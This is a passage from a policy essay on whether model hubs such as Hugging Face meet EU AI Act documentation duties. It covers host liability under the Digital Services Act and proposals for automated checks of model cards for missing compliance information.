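Similarly, of the 132 commits that mentioned the Act, 63 concerned statements about compliance or responsibility, and most of the others concerned tools or explanatory material in Spaces.

The 0.033% figure doesn't measure compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that a developer can comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a training summary. They also left out cards that were not in English or were in private or gated repositories. Most importantly, the 4.2 million cards include those for datasets, demonstration apps, small classifiers and lightly modified models, and Article 53 probably doesn't apply to most of these. The researchers nevertheless describe a large gap that requires immediate action, a stronger claim than their figures support. A better study would identify the original models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP,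 then check each for a training summary, a copyright policy and a statement of limitations.

### What a host owes

The European Union's main law for online platforms, the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), covers hosts, which are services that store information at their users' request. Hugging Face seems to fit this definition, and Gorwa and Veale describe it as a hosting intermediary. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, hosts must give people a way to report illegal content. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, explains that hosts are not liable for such content unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. They also have no general duty to monitor what users upload.

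Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that a hub might be legally exposed if its users break the AI Act, but do not explain how. The best argument for this is the DSA's broad definition of illegal content, which includes information connected with an unlawful activity. Supplying a general-purpose model without the required documentation is arguably such an activity.

A hub is very unlikely to be liable for a missing card just because it hosts the model. Allen & Overy explains that a report gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A blank card does not meet that standard, because the host would also need to know how much compute the training took, whether the release was commercial, whether the exemption applied, and whether the developer had sent the documentation to other companies privately. Even a host that lost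 its protection would be liable only if a law made it responsible.

However, a platform is the provider of any general-purpose model that it develops and publishes under its own name. This applies to Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft.

Regulators have so far shown more interest in hubs because of illegal content than because of safety documentation. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, published tests of popular image-editing tools hosted by Hugging Face. Seven of the top nine removed the clothes from a picture of a woman when given a plain request. Only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

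A ban on AI systems that produce such images took effect on 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to document a general-purpose model. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services. The announcement did not mention any model hub.

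### Whether hubs should check for missing information

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want hubs to check repositories automatically. They compare this to GitHub's security alerts, which warn developers when their code depends on software with a known security flaw. The hub would work out whether a model needs compliance information, look for it, and notify the owner if it is missing. It would also supply templates, and perhaps a language model to help revise the model card.

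A guide on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), already explains how developers can work out whether the duties apply to them. But an alert could reach developers who wouldn't look for such a guide because they have never heard of the Act.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models grade how fully it covers each topic. The majority decides. They scored 50 models for less than $3, or under $0.06 each. At that price, checking every model on Hugging Face would cost at most about

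3,030,698 × $0.06 ≈ $182,000

and the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads would cost less than $6,000.

The system would need changes before a hub could use it for this purpose. Its legal baseline is Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, but the duties for general-purpose models are in Annexes XI and XII. Mamirov and colleagues tested it on several kinds of model. Those tests show that it can handle different formats, but not that an expert would agree with its judgements.

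GitHub's alerts work because software can compare version numbers with a list of known faults. There is no such list of models that break the AI Act, and several of the relevant facts are not on the hub at all:

| Subject | What software could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the duties apply | The model's task, size and listed base model | Undeclared training compute, or whether the release was commercial |
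| Licence | Whether it is a standard open-source licence | Whether a custom restriction is proportionate |
| Training summary | Whether it exists and follows the official template | Whether it leaves out a dataset |
| Copyright policy | Whether the card links to one | Whether the developer followed it |
| Limitations | Whether there is any text besides a placeholder | Whether the text is true, or based on a test |
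| Information for other developers | Whether the card covers the items in Annex XII | Whether the developer supplied them privately |

The first row could still save a lot of work. A hub could start with models that generate text, images or video, have more than a billion parameters, and have no listed base model. This would exclude most small classifiers and documented fine-tunes, but it would wrongly flag some fine-tunes whose base model isn't listed. The hub should therefore use the alert to ask the owner whether the duties apply, not to declare that the model breaks the law.

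The main danger is that owners will paste in whatever text clears the alert. Many have already copied risk sections from one another. A template with the sentence "This model complies with the EU AI Act" would probably produce thousands of identical statements. A hub that displayed a green tick beside such a sentence would make the problem worse, because users might think somebody had checked the model.

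Templates should ask for facts instead. A useful answer might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We trained this model from scratch with about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The training summary and copyright policy are in this repository. We tested the model only in English, and it gave wrong doses for 14 of 200 questions about medicines.

A developer could still lie, but each statement is specific enough to challenge. The last sentence would help users anywhere, even those who have never heard of the Act.

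Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that checks would also protect the hub, but this is less certain. Under the DSA, a host does not lose its protection merely by voluntarily looking for illegal content, but what it finds may still count as knowledge. A hub that records thousands of apparent violations and does nothing could be in a weaker position than one that never looked. A hub could reduce this risk by reporting only which information is missing, which is all the software can reliably determine, and leaving the legal conclusion to the provider.
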